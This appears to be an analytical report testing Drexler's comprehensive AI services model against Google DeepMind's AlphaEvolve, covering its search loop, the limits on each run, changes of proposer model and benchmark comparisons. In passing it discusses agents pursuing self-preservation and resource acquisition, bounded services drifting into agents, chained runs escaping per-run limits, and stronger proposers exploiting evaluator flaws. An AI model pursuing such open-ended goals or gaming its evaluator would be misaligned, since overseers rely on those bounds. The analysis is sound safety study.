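# AlphaEvolve and similar evolutionary search systems as a test of comprehensive AI services

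## What did the comprehensive AI services model promise?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general ability comes from a growing collection of task-performing systems, and no single system needs to have all of it. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that services would be safer than an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve goals of its own, without being less useful. He was responding to a common view among people who worked on AI safety that a sufficiently advanced AI would be such an agent. Systems developed some years later, in which a general language model writes programs and an automatic test scores them, offer a way to check both the safety and the usefulness claims. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

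### The agent that Drexler argued against

The older picture goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later discussion, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), commonly placed this whole process inside one system, which Drexler calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. Such an agent can take on any task, modifies itself to become more capable, and pursues goals about the state of the world. Its abilities and the process that produces new ones are parts of the same opaque system.

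Bostrom explained in detail why such a system would be dangerous. Agents with a wide range of final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones: to stay in existence, keep their goals intact, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that an aim as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could lead a system to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepted this reasoning but argued that it applies only to goals that reach into the indefinite future. A system that has to translate one sentence gains nothing by seizing more computers, however intelligent it is.

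Drexler thinks the agent picture appeals to people partly because the only high-level intelligence they know is their own. Unlike an organism, software doesn't have to survive from day to day, learn from its individual experience or change itself to improve. A developer can copy it, start it when there is work, shut it down afterwards and replace it with a better version trained on data from thousands of other copies.

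Drexler rejected two arguments that AGI agents were nearly unavoidable: that self-improving AI might turn into them on its own, and that they might be too valuable for anyone to resist building. He still thought someone would probably build one unless others prevented it, because so many people wanted to see one. His claim is therefore that AGI agents are unnecessary, and their existence would refute it only if they could do valuable work that services could not.

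### What counts as a service

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, typically delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The client may be a person who wants a spacecraft designed, or another program that needs the objects in an image identified. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI safety has taken place, applies the term to the system that does the work, and contrasts it with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. The wiki's usage is more convenient, so in this report an AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a client.

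The first half of this definition excludes very little. Drexler counts the route planner inside a self-driving car as a service to the rest of the car, and he called the services model "extraordinarily flexible". Almost any useful software has some kind of client, so the fact that a system serves one is almost no evidence that it is safe, and any assurance of safety has to come from the limits.

Drexler's main example is language translation. A translation system takes in one piece of text, returns another, and is then done. But translating well can require knowledge of almost any subject. A translator of chemistry textbooks needs some chemistry, and a translator of novels needs to understand people's motives and cultural references. Drexler mentioned psychology, philosophy, history and geophysics among the subjects that would help. Google's neural translation system, which had set a new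 standard a few years earlier, had learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs, yet it had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given. Drexler argued that a far more intelligent translator would not need a broader goal either.

The translation system's task was implicit in its training examples, in the measure of quality that training improved, and in the limits on its running cost, so no one had to formally define translation to keep the system to that task.

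Translation is a favourable case, though, because the input arrives complete, the output is only text, and the system needs no goals about what happens next. Drexler left open how many other tasks are like this. He expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself when people applied it to jobs such as driving cars or engineering a city's transport, but he warned that the same knowledge could create enormous risks if used by an autonomous corporation whose only aim was profit.

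### Separating development from use

In Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model, developing new services is itself a service. Without this, a collection of translators, route planners and theorem provers would fall well short of general intelligence, because every new task would have to wait for human engineers. In the model, a client describes what is wanted. Some systems ask for clarification and suggest ways to build it, others design, train and test the product, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico, summarizes the idea with the slogan that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. On this account, general intelligence is the capacity to supply a competent system for whatever task comes up, and many systems working together can have that capacity.

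The slogan rests on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. The two are hard to separate in humans, though Drexler asks us to imagine an expert who can't form long-term memories because of a drug but still solves difficult problems brilliantly. Software developers separate them routinely. A training process produces a system, the developer releases it, and the released version can stay unchanged while it works.

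Drexler saw practical advantages in keeping development and application apart:

- A program that translates text has no use for the apparatus needed to build AI systems, so there is no reason to burden it with one.
- Development can use far more data, computation and time than a single use of the product would justify.
- Developers can pool experience. The next version of a car's driving software can learn from millions of miles a day driven by the whole fleet.
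- A product that stays fixed in use is one that people can test thoroughly before they release it, which Drexler thought might be the most important advantage of all.

The separation also changes what it means for AI to improve itself. AI tools can help people make better AI tools, which can help make still better ones, without any tool rewriting its own code. In a talk that Effective Altruism (2018) published, Drexler described this as the improvement of a technology base. When someone finds a better learning method, developers adopt it in the research process and in a wider range of services. The resulting feedback could be very fast, but it would happen across a whole field of research, much as progress in chip-making happens across an industry rather than within a particular chip.

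The model includes agents as one class of product. People will want systems that plan and act, and Drexler expected development services to supply them, preferably as stable agents with a defined job. But he denied that progress depends on an agent doing the development. He compared the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and found that none requires universal competence. He argued that an agent combining them all would be harder to build than the separate tools and would offer no added benefit.

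### Four senses of "bounded"

A system can have some of the limits on a service without having the others. This report uses its own division of those limits into four kinds, given below.

- *Resources and time.* The system has a fixed allowance of computing and has to finish by a deadline. A phone app might have two seconds in which to translate a menu.
- *Knowledge and skills.* The system lacks information or abilities that its task does not call for. A vision system trained only on street scenes cannot prove theorems.
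- *The task pursued.* The system works towards a particular result and then stops, as a translator does at the end of the text.
- *Effects in the world.* The system can change only certain things. Drexler imagined future software for cancer research that would run experiments, but only in particular laboratories.

Drexler has a similar list, in which developers limit an objective by its purpose, its scope of action, the resources they allot to it and the side effects they permit. The list omits knowledge and skills, which need to be listed separately because translation, the model's central example, deliberately has no such limit. A translation system may know as much as its developers can teach it, so its safety has to come from something else.

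Drexler pointed out that developers can restrict a system's knowledge and skills from outside, even when nobody understands how its neural network represents what it has learned. They can withhold information, make the network smaller, reset its memory after each job or train it on a narrow curriculum. He also distinguished, less explicitly, between what a system knows and what it can do. A translation system might know a good deal about traffic, but he expected that an efficient one would never be able to plan a vehicle's path. General language models have cast doubt on that expectation, because they translate, write code and plan journeys with the same network.

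A precise objective is no substitute for any of these limits. Drexler illustrated the danger with a learning system that has full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. This objective is easy to state and success can be measured exactly, but the task has no end point and nothing confines its effects. If the system had bet on a fall in share prices, it could profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

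### A proposer and an evaluator

An evolutionary search system can be built from two main parts. The proposer is a general language model that writes computer programs. The evaluator is code that runs each program and returns scores, for instance for how quickly it sorts a list or how tightly it packs circles into a square. A program database stores the candidates with their scores, and the next request to the proposer includes some of the better ones to improve on. This search loop repeats until it has used up its budget, and the client receives the best program. Such a system resembles a service because the client chooses the problem, the work ends when the budget runs out, and the result is code that people can inspect and test before using it. The proposer does not need any goal beyond writing the next candidate.

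Drexler sketched something close to this in 2019, when he considered how AI might design complicated engineering products. His sketch centered on a cycle that would propose candidate designs, simulate them, score them against objectives and constraints, and then try again. A shared library, roughly equivalent to the program database, would store earlier designs so that later searches could build on them. He also noted that automated search in AI research still depended on people to define the search space, and he expected this to remain so for some time.

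The likeness between that sketch and AlphaEvolve is an inference from the two designs, since Drexler wrote years before AlphaEvolve existed. It is also incomplete, because Drexler placed two more layers before the search, one to talk with the client and another to turn the client's loosely stated wishes into technical specifications, which the two sides would then refine together. A search loop like AlphaEvolve's begins after that work, with an evaluator already in place, and can disregard any requirement the evaluator doesn't measure.

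### Description and advice

On the slides, Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part is that AI already develops this way. Researchers build systems that translate languages, steer cars, recognise faces or beat Go masters, and they use more and more automated tools to build them. The prescriptive part is that developers should deliberately keep to this pattern to avoid the risks of a self-modifying agent. Drexler thought it fortunate that the two parts agree, since developers more readily adopt safety measures that do not slow them down.

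Drexler's description and his advice can fail separately. If developers turned to agents with open-ended goals, the description would be wrong, but the advice might still be good, provided that services could do the same work. If services kept doing the work but lost their limits as they became more capable, people could still call them services and the description would hold in name, but following the advice would no longer add much safety. To support Drexler, a system such as AlphaEvolve must therefore be good enough for people to choose it over the alternatives, and it must keep its limits while it does the job.

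His case rests on four claims that evidence of this sort can bear on:

1. Services can match AGI agents in practical value.
2. Optimising a system for a bounded task narrows the system to that task.
3. People can automate AI research, to the point where AI technology improves itself recursively, without building agents that modify themselves.
4. Services can together cover all tasks, provided that they include the service of developing new services.

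The first claim is the hardest to test directly, because there is no AGI agent of the kind Drexler described to compare with a service. The nearest available rivals are specialist systems, which developers design or train for one family of tasks, and autonomous agents, which are language-model systems that choose their own steps and tools over a long task. Neither is an exact substitute. An autonomous agent that repairs a faulty program and then stops has a client, a bounded task and an end point, so it may be another service on Drexler's terms. If such an agent outperformed AlphaEvolve, that would be evidence against one way of building services. It would be evidence against the services model as a whole only if the advantage came from something services are supposed to do without, such as open-ended goals or the ability to modify itself.

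### Drexler's caveats

Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and he suggested thinking of AGI as a branch off the path of automated research. Services that can build any kind of AI system could also build an AGI agent, and would make building one easier. They might also help people understand and control such an agent, but he wrote that they "mitigate but do not solve" the problem. The lack of a bright line matters for classifying real systems, because a search loop that a researcher runs once on a geometry problem may have the same code as one permanently connected to a company's servers, yet the two can differ greatly in what they can affect.

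Drexler also worried that services that are each stable and limited could, when combined, behave like an agent that nobody set out to build. He saw no reason why this had to happen, and he thought it strange to assume that competing services would naturally merge into a single agent. But he took the possibility seriously because evolution had produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures. Some drift in that direction can happen without any system planning it, since people tend to keep running software they find useful, and services that earn money tend to get more resources. Drexler compared these tendencies to those of an economy, which can grow and absorb resources without having a will.

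To find out when such tendencies become dangerous, Drexler called for research on how to design stable, transparent systems and on how agent-like behaviour could arise in systems that nobody intended as agents. He thought the most difficult problems would come from people who deliberately build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Other dangers on his list require no agent. People with bad intentions could use powerful services to do harm, and companies could use them to make products more addictive, even if each service stays within its task.

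## How does one AlphaEvolve run work, and is it a service?

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that also searched for programs by trial and selection. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch. Because many mathematical problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, FunSearch paired a language model with an evaluator. The model's weights stayed fixed during the search.

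One of their problems was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid of *n* dimensions, with three positions along each axis, such that no three of the points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The researchers wrote most of the program by hand, and FunSearch supplied only the function that assigned each point a priority. The program built a set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that did not complete a line. The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority and ended with one that produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any found before.

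The result was a short program, so the researchers could read it and learn from it. In a related problem, they noticed that the best program treated certain groups of coordinates alike, so they restricted later searches to sets with that symmetry and got better results.

The ability to find something new came mostly from the process around the language model. FunSearch drew about a million samples from a fast model called Codey, and the results did not depend much on which model the researchers used. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), one of the researchers recalls that the models of the time were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and credits the creativity to "hill climbing in the code space", which means making many small changes and building on those that raise the score.

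*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Google DeepMind, describes a much larger version of FunSearch. FunSearch changed a single Python function of up to 20 lines, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and its tests can run for hours on many machines. It needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. It also gets better results with better language models, which FunSearch did not.

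### The search loop

In outline, a run works like this:

```
database = [initial program and its scores]

while the budget lasts:
    parent, inspirations = choose programs from database
    prompt = instructions + parent + inspirations + their scores
    edit   = proposer(prompt)
    child  = parent with edit applied
    scores = evaluator(child)
    add child and scores to database

return the best program in database
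```

The loop steps described here come from the white paper, and the stopping condition comes from Google's cloud service. In practice, the system runs many passes through the loop at once, so a slow test in one does not delay the others.

Before the run starts, the client writes a complete program and marks the only parts that may change, with a comment line before and after each. The code in these parts can start out as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The client also writes the evaluator, usually a Python function that returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the goal is to find large graphs with a certain property, for instance, the evaluator would run the candidate program to generate a graph, check that the graph has the property, and return its size.

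Novikov and colleagues illustrate the next steps with a program that trains an image classifier. The client marks the network's design and training settings as open to change and leaves the evaluation function unmarked. On each pass, the database supplies a parent program to modify and other programs as inspiration, and the prompt includes their code and scores. In the example, the prompt contains an earlier program that labelled 79.6% of images correctly and the current one, which reached 86.2%. Clients can add background material such as equations or research papers. They can also let the language model suggest better instructions for the prompt, which are stored in a second database and evolve alongside the programs.

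The proposer returns search-and-replace edits, which give the exact lines to remove and their replacements. For the classifier, it suggested increasing the number of main building blocks in the network from three to six and using a training method that discourages large weights. The system applies the edits to the parent and sends the result to the evaluator. Google's researchers used two models as the proposer, Gemini 2.0 Flash for its speed and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas.

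Testing a candidate program can take far more computing than writing it. Clients can set easy tests first and harder ones later, so that bad programs are rejected before much computing is used on them. Novikov and colleagues thought it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing to test each candidate, spread over many machines, because AlphaEvolve needs relatively few candidates. Some qualities, such as the simplicity of the code, are difficult to measure with a formula, so the client can have a separate call to a language model grade the program on them and add the grade to its scores.

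The database then stores the program with its scores and output. It also has to keep different kinds of program, because a search that always chose the highest scorer as the next parent could get stuck on a design that no small change improves. FunSearch did this by dividing its programs into separate populations, called islands. From time to time it emptied the worse half of the islands and restocked each with a copy of a leading program from one of the remaining islands. AlphaEvolve combines islands with an idea from the MAP-Elites algorithm, which keeps the best example of each of many kinds of solution.

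Most edits are modest, but they build on one another. One program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices developed through 15 mutations, which changed its optimiser, starting values and measure of error. For many mathematical problems, the evolving program is a search procedure that receives the best construction so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Several procedures may therefore contribute to the final construction in turn, with early ones suited to large gains and later ones to fine adjustments.

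None of these steps ends the search. The loop doesn't test whether the problem is solved, and for many open problems nobody knows the best possible score. The only limit Novikov and colleagues mention is an overall computing budget. With FunSearch, the user could retrieve the best program so far at any point. The operator therefore has to set the limit on time and resources.

### Comparison with Drexler's design system

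In section 26.4 of his report, Drexler called the core cycle of his engineering design system "iterative generate-and-test". AlphaEvolve applies the same cycle to programs. Drexler's system would simulate a machine to test it, but AlphaEvolve can usually run the candidate program itself. This is an advantage because a simulated aircraft may behave differently from a real one. AlphaEvolve's test cases may still differ from the inputs the program receives in use.

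Drexler thought such a system would avoid the classic dangers of AI agents because no component would have the task of improving its own structure or optimising the state of the world. AlphaEvolve's components fit this description, at least when the program they work on is not part of AlphaEvolve. The proposer writes an edit, the evaluator scores the result, and the database picks the next parent.

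Drexler's design also included a dialogue to turn the client's wishes into specifications, with the client free to use sketches, gestures and references to earlier designs. AlphaEvolve's clients have to do most of this work themselves and write the result as an evaluator. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes a helper that can tell them whether their problem is suitable and advise them on writing the evaluator. Google also recommends that they debug the evaluator with an ordinary coding agent and test whether it catches deliberately broken programs.

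So some of the dialogue does take place, but before the run. The search loop has no step for checking whether a strange program with a high score is what the client had in mind. A client who dislikes the result can correct the evaluator and start again, which amounts to a slow version of the refinement Drexler wanted.

His system would also have scored designs against requirements the client never stated. He suggested predictive models of human approval could add standard features by default and remove options with obviously bad side effects. AlphaEvolve's optional grading by a language model could do a little of this, but only for qualities the client thinks to ask about.

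Drexler's shared library would carry earlier designs into new projects, whereas each run on Google's service has its own collection of programs. The proposer partly makes up for this because it was trained on a great deal of other people's code. Drexler also expected specialised components, because he thought the methods for designing circuits, aircraft and molecules would be quite distinct. AlphaEvolve uses one general proposer across fields, and the client adapts the system to each field through the starting program, the background material and the evaluator.

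In Drexler's design, AI would help screen the search results and compare them with competing designs, and experience in use would inform later work. AlphaEvolve returns its best programs and leaves these steps to the client. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering at the software company JetBrains, says that his engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Drexler would probably approve, since he regarded human oversight as part of what makes a design valuable, but AlphaEvolve automates only the middle of the process he described.

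### Limits on a run

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026). Google supplies the language models, the program database and the software that builds the prompts (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*). Customers run the evaluator on their own machines, which can be anything from a laptop to a supercomputer (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026). The customer's software requests a candidate program, tests it and sends the scores back.

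Google calls a run an "experiment". Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* sets these limits on each one:

| Setting | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 100 | 2 to 100,000 |
| Total time | 24 hours | up to 7 days |
| Programs in progress at once | 1 | 1 to 30 |
| Inactivity before the run pauses | 2 or 5 hours, depending on location | up to the default |

The run stops when it reaches either its program limit or its time limit. Google's example is a run to improve a sorting function, with a limit of 250 programs, 8 in progress at once, and 24 hours. Running 8 programs at once for 24 hours provides 192 hours of evaluation time, or about 46 minutes per program. The real allowance is a little smaller because the proposer uses some of that time to write the programs.

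Google recommends that customers stop any candidate after 30 minutes. Even if every candidate took that long, the run in the example would finish all 250 in about 16 hours. But a run with the maximum of 100,000 programs would allow only about three minutes for each, even with 30 in progress at once for the full seven days.

These settings limit the number of candidates and the time, but not the computing power the customer uses to test the candidates. Forty-six minutes costs almost nothing on a laptop but could be very expensive on Frontier, the supercomputer on which Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested candidates from AlphaEvolve. The customer also has to enforce the 30-minute cutoff and check each candidate for forbidden commands before running it. Google therefore limits its own share of the work, while the limits on the rest depend on how well the customer's software works.

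Because the customer runs the evaluator, they can halt the search simply by having their machines stop requesting and scoring candidates. The service pauses the run once the inactivity limit has passed, and someone has to resume it.

A run is thus limited in time and in the number of programs, but the customer can start another as soon as it ends. They can use the best program from one run as the starting program for the next, although Google advises against starting from code that is already close to the best possible, because the search then has little room to improve it. Google allows each customer project 30 active runs at a time in each location. This limits how fast a customer can use the service, but not how much they can use it in total. The payments company Klarna, an early user, reported a search of nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, which would take at least three runs under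 the present seven-day limit. It is also unclear whether a completed run is final, because Google Cloud's reference describes it as finished for good in one place and lists it among the runs a customer can resume in another.

Splitting the work into short runs may not hurt the results much. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) tested FunSearch on three mathematical problems and found that extended searches brought little benefit, while many shorter ones worked far better. AlphaEvolve evolves longer programs and might gain more from a long run. But if the finding carries over, it helps Drexler's case in one respect, because a tight limit on each run would remove little of the system's value. It would also mean that the sensible way to use such a system is to start it repeatedly.

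Drexler expected competition to keep services within bounds, because a provider that wastes time and computing on a job will lose to one that doesn't. That pressure doesn't limit how many jobs a client orders. A script that started a new run whenever the last one ended would make the search continuous without breaking any of the limits in the table. To bound the whole series, someone would have to set a budget for all the runs together.

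### Changes of proposer

Drexler borrowed from software engineering the principle of separating what a system does from how it does it. Engineers decide what behaviour they want, then look for a way to implement it, and they can later replace the implementation without disturbing the programs that rely on it. Google's service is a good test of this principle because Google changed the default proposer three times in four months. The default was gemini-2.5-flash until June 30, 2026, when Google replaced it with gemini-3.5-flash. Google then switched to gemini-3.8-flash on September 29 and to gemini-4-argon on October 26.

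Customers who had not chosen a model got the new one automatically when they started a new run. They could keep the same starting program, marked blocks and evaluator. In this sense the principle held up well. AlphaEvolve was suited to it from the beginning because Novikov and colleagues designed the loop to work with any capable language model.

A change of model would have made little difference to FunSearch's results, but AlphaEvolve's results improve as its proposer model improves, so the same request could produce a better program in November than in June. Most customers will welcome this, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to repeat an earlier run exactly. Customers can specify a model by name, but only from Google's current list, which no longer includes gemini-2.5-flash.

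Drexler wanted products to stay fixed in use so that people could test them first. AlphaEvolve meets this condition within a run, since each run keeps the model it started with. But the model can change between runs, and tests of the old one may reveal little about the new one. The evaluator stays the same unless the customer changes it, so an evaluator that was adequate for a weak model may have to score the work of a much stronger one, which can find the evaluator's flaws more easily.

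Separating function from implementation therefore makes a service easy to improve, but it also makes changes inside the service easy to overlook. The description "software that improves a program according to a score" was equally accurate in June and in October, so a customer could not have learned from it that the model writing the programs had become far more capable. Of the four kinds of limit a service can have, the interface fixes the limits on time and number of attempts but sets none on the proposer's knowledge or skills.

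### Whether AlphaEvolve is an agent

Google regularly calls AlphaEvolve an agent. Novikov and colleagues call it an "evolutionary coding agent", and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also use the word "agent". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by the mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors, instead describes it as "a sophisticated search algorithm" at its core. For Drexler's purposes, the important questions are who sets the goal, what the system remembers between steps, and what ends its work.

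The client sets the goal. According to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026), clients provide a baseline algorithm and their goals, and AlphaEvolve searches for a better one. The proposer can try many ways to raise the score, but it cannot replace the evaluator or switch to a different problem. Even when it suggests new instructions for its own prompts, the client's evaluator still scores the resulting programs.

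The proposer keeps no memory between calls, because its weights do not change and each call starts afresh from the prompt. The run's memory is the program database, which lets it build on 15 earlier edits even though no single call produced more than one of them. Drexler pointed out that digital systems can keep memory physically separate from the part that does the work, so that developers can control what a system carries over. AlphaEvolve is built this way. One call can influence a later one only through text stored in the database, and customers can retrieve and read every program there.

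A run ends when the budget or time runs out, or when the client stops it. The proposer cannot extend the run and does not decide when the result is good enough. Unlike an autonomous agent, it also does not choose what to do next, because ordinary code takes it through the same sequence every time.

By these standards, a single AlphaEvolve run is a fairly clear example of a service. The system is an agent only in the weaker sense that it writes and tests thousands of programs without a person approving each step. It still fits Drexler's model, which includes agents with bounded tasks.

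The answer could be different for a larger system that includes AlphaEvolve. Google provides a "Skill", a package that lets coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code operate the service. Such an agent could choose the problem, write the evaluator, read the results and decide whether to start another run. It would be AlphaEvolve's client, which Drexler's definition permits. Each run would still have its limits, but the agent, or the people who instructed it, would set the goal, keep the memory between runs and decide when to stop.

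## Does it beat systems built for a single task?

A bounded service supports Drexler's argument only if people can't get much better results from an alternative. One alternative is a system built for a single task, which is close to what Drexler expected most services to be. AlphaEvolve uses general language models instead. If it beats specialist systems, services are competitive, but not as separately trained narrow systems, and the language models proposing solutions have no limit on their knowledge and skills. If specialist systems win, developers have a practical reason to keep building them, and can limit a system's knowledge and skills without giving up performance.

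The published results compare evolutionary search with AI systems built for the same task, code that experts tuned by hand, and the simple program the search started from. Only a win over a specialist AI shows that a general proposer can replace one. Beating hand-tuned code still shows that the service is useful, but improving on the starting program may show only that the program was poor.

### Matrix multiplication

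AlphaEvolve can be compared with a specialist AI on matrix multiplication because Google DeepMind had already built one for that task, AlphaTensor. Introduced in 2022, AlphaTensor treated the search for multiplication methods as a game and learned to play it through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward.

The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving grows for large matrices, because a computer can divide them into blocks and apply the same method to the blocks. The number of multiplications a method needs is called its rank. Applying Strassen's method twice gives a rank of 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaTensor reduced this to 47, but only for arithmetic in which 0 and 1 are the only numbers. AlphaEvolve found a method of rank 48 that works for complex numbers,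 and therefore for ordinary numbers too.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It improved on the best known rank for 14, matched it for 38 and did worse on two.

The comparison is with the best earlier result from any source. AlphaTensor held only two of the 54 records, and AlphaEvolve matched both, so none of the 14 records AlphaEvolve beat was AlphaTensor's. Six of the 14 belonged to the mathematician A. V. Smirnov and four to Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer. Three dated from 1969 and 1971, and the last combined Smirnov's work with Strassen's. AlphaEvolve matched or beat the record on 52 of the 54 sizes. AlphaTensor's results can't have been better than the records, so on those 52 sizes AlphaEvolve did at least as well as AlphaTensor in ordinary arithmetic, wherever AlphaTensor had a result. AlphaTensor's rank of 47 for 4×4 matrices falls outside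 this comparison.

AlphaEvolve fell short in two cases, both times against more specialised methods. It needed 108 multiplications to multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 one, compared with Smirnov's 104. It needed 156 to multiply two 6×6 matrices, compared with 153. Novikov and colleagues found that the evolved programs often ran out of memory on sizes beyond 5×5.

AlphaEvolve found the multiplication methods by evolving better versions of a program that searches for them, starting from a standard one that the researchers supplied and that uses numerical optimisation. The evaluator ran each version on several matrix sizes from many random starting points and recorded the lowest rank reached and how often the program reached it. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole numbers or halves so that the result would be exact. For some sizes, the researchers got further by adding their own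 ideas to the starting program. The evolved program can only search for ways to multiply matrices, so it is a specialist system, and in Drexler's terms AlphaEvolve was a service that developed a new service.

Other specialist methods soon matched AlphaEvolve's results on some problems. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) used flip graph search, which involves no language model. The search starts from a correct multiplication method and makes random changes that keep it correct. Each multiplication in the method has three parts: a combination of entries from the first matrix, a combination from the second, and a list of places where the product is needed in the answer. When two multiplications share one part, the search can rearrange their other parts. When they share two parts, it can merge the two multiplications into one, which lowers the rank.

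Kauers and Wood joined two methods for smaller matrices and searched from there, reaching a rank of 54 for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×6 one. This matched AlphaEvolve's result, which had improved on the old record of 56. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that Kauers and Wood found another of the 14 improvements at about the same time as AlphaEvolve.

The two approaches have also produced better results in combination. Kauers and Wood improved some more records by starting from AlphaEvolve's methods. They could use only nine of the 13 they considered new, because flip graph searches normally work in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where one half does not exist. Earlier, flip graph search had stalled at rank 97 for 5×5 matrices when it began from the ordinary method, but it easily reached 95 when it began from AlphaTensor's rank-96 method. Reusing AlphaEvolve's methods also partly checks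 them independently, since a flip graph search needs a correct method to start from.

*Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) took the specialist approach much further. It covered all 680 combinations of sizes from 2 to 16 and improved the best known rank for 207 of them. Perminov notes that methods found by AI often contain large integers, fractions or complex numbers, which make them slower on real hardware. For 84 combinations, the paper gives methods that use only −1, 0 and 1 where earlier ones had needed other numbers. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored programs mainly on rank, so a method with fractions could score as well as one that used only −1, 0 and 1.

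A general proposer can therefore match or beat specialists on a problem they have worked on for decades, but it has not made them obsolete. Its main advantage may be that it needs less preparation. AlphaTensor was built and trained for this one purpose, whereas AlphaEvolve needed a starting program and an evaluator, and could then be applied to another subject with the same language models.

### Scheduling in Google's data centres

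Google's data centres run a scheduler called Borg, which assigns each incoming job to a machine. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are mostly idle, so the idle capacity is stranded. Borg first finds the machines that can run the job and then ranks them with a scoring rule. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve that rule, starting from the one already in use. The result was short enough to write on one line:

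score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job would take half of each on one machine, but 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory on another. The first machine scores −3 and the second −5.25, so the first ranks higher. The last two terms penalise uneven fits because these leave capacity stranded.

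AlphaEvolve tested candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, and the researchers then checked the best one on more recent data that the search had not used. After Google introduced the new rule across all its data centres, it measured that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing resources, a figure only Google can check. The gain was over hand-tuned code already running at very large scale, which makes it more impressive than a larger gain over a weak starting program.

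Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over a specialist AI, a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning to make the decisions. They report that the evolved code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no performance figures for the neural network, so readers can't check that the evolved code performed better. The other advantages are plausible because the evolved code is a one-line formula, and an engineer can calculate by hand what it will do with any job.

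Those are the advantages Drexler wanted from separating development from use. The scheduler runs a fixed formula, not the language model that proposed it. The formula's possible effects are small because Borg has already excluded every machine that could not do the job. A bad formula could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

### What the general model adds

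In an ablation study, Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out which ones matter. They tested it on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On matrix multiplication, results got significantly worse when they used only a small language model. On both problems, results got worse when they left background information out of the prompt, which suggests that the proposer uses that information. Results on both also got worse when the model started from the same initial program every time instead of building on earlier candidates. General ability therefore contributes a good deal, but only together with the search loop. These tests compare stronger and weaker general models, so they can't show how well a proposer trained only for matrix multiplication would have done.

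### Tests on computer systems at Berkeley

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, report a large set of tests from outside Google. They applied OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve's main ideas, to 11 problems in the design of computer systems. They chose this field because researchers can usually test a candidate solution easily by running it on a typical workload and measuring its speed or cost. Because they used OpenEvolve, their results test the general method but do not repeat Google's own experiments.

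| Problem | Compared with | Result | Time and maximum model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | Published design | Repair score of 95%, against 86% | 8 hours, $10 |
| Sending data between clouds | Published design | Same cost | 1 hour, $5 |
| Placing AI models on processors | Published design | 18.5% better | 40 minutes, $5 |
| Reordering tables for a language model to read | Published design | 3 to 3.9 times faster, with similar quality | 1 hour, $7 |
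| Using cheap, interruptible cloud machines | Published design | 7% greater savings on average | 5 hours, $20 |
| Simplifying a language model's attention calculations | Published design | 7% better on average | 4 hours, $15 |
| Balancing work between processors | An AI company's private code | 2 to 5 times faster, with similar balance | 5 hours, $10 |
| Using interruptible machines in several regions | Adapted one-region design | 26% lower cost | 1 hour, $5 |
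| Ordering database transactions in advance | Method designed for a harder setting | 20% to 34% better | 2 hours, $20 |
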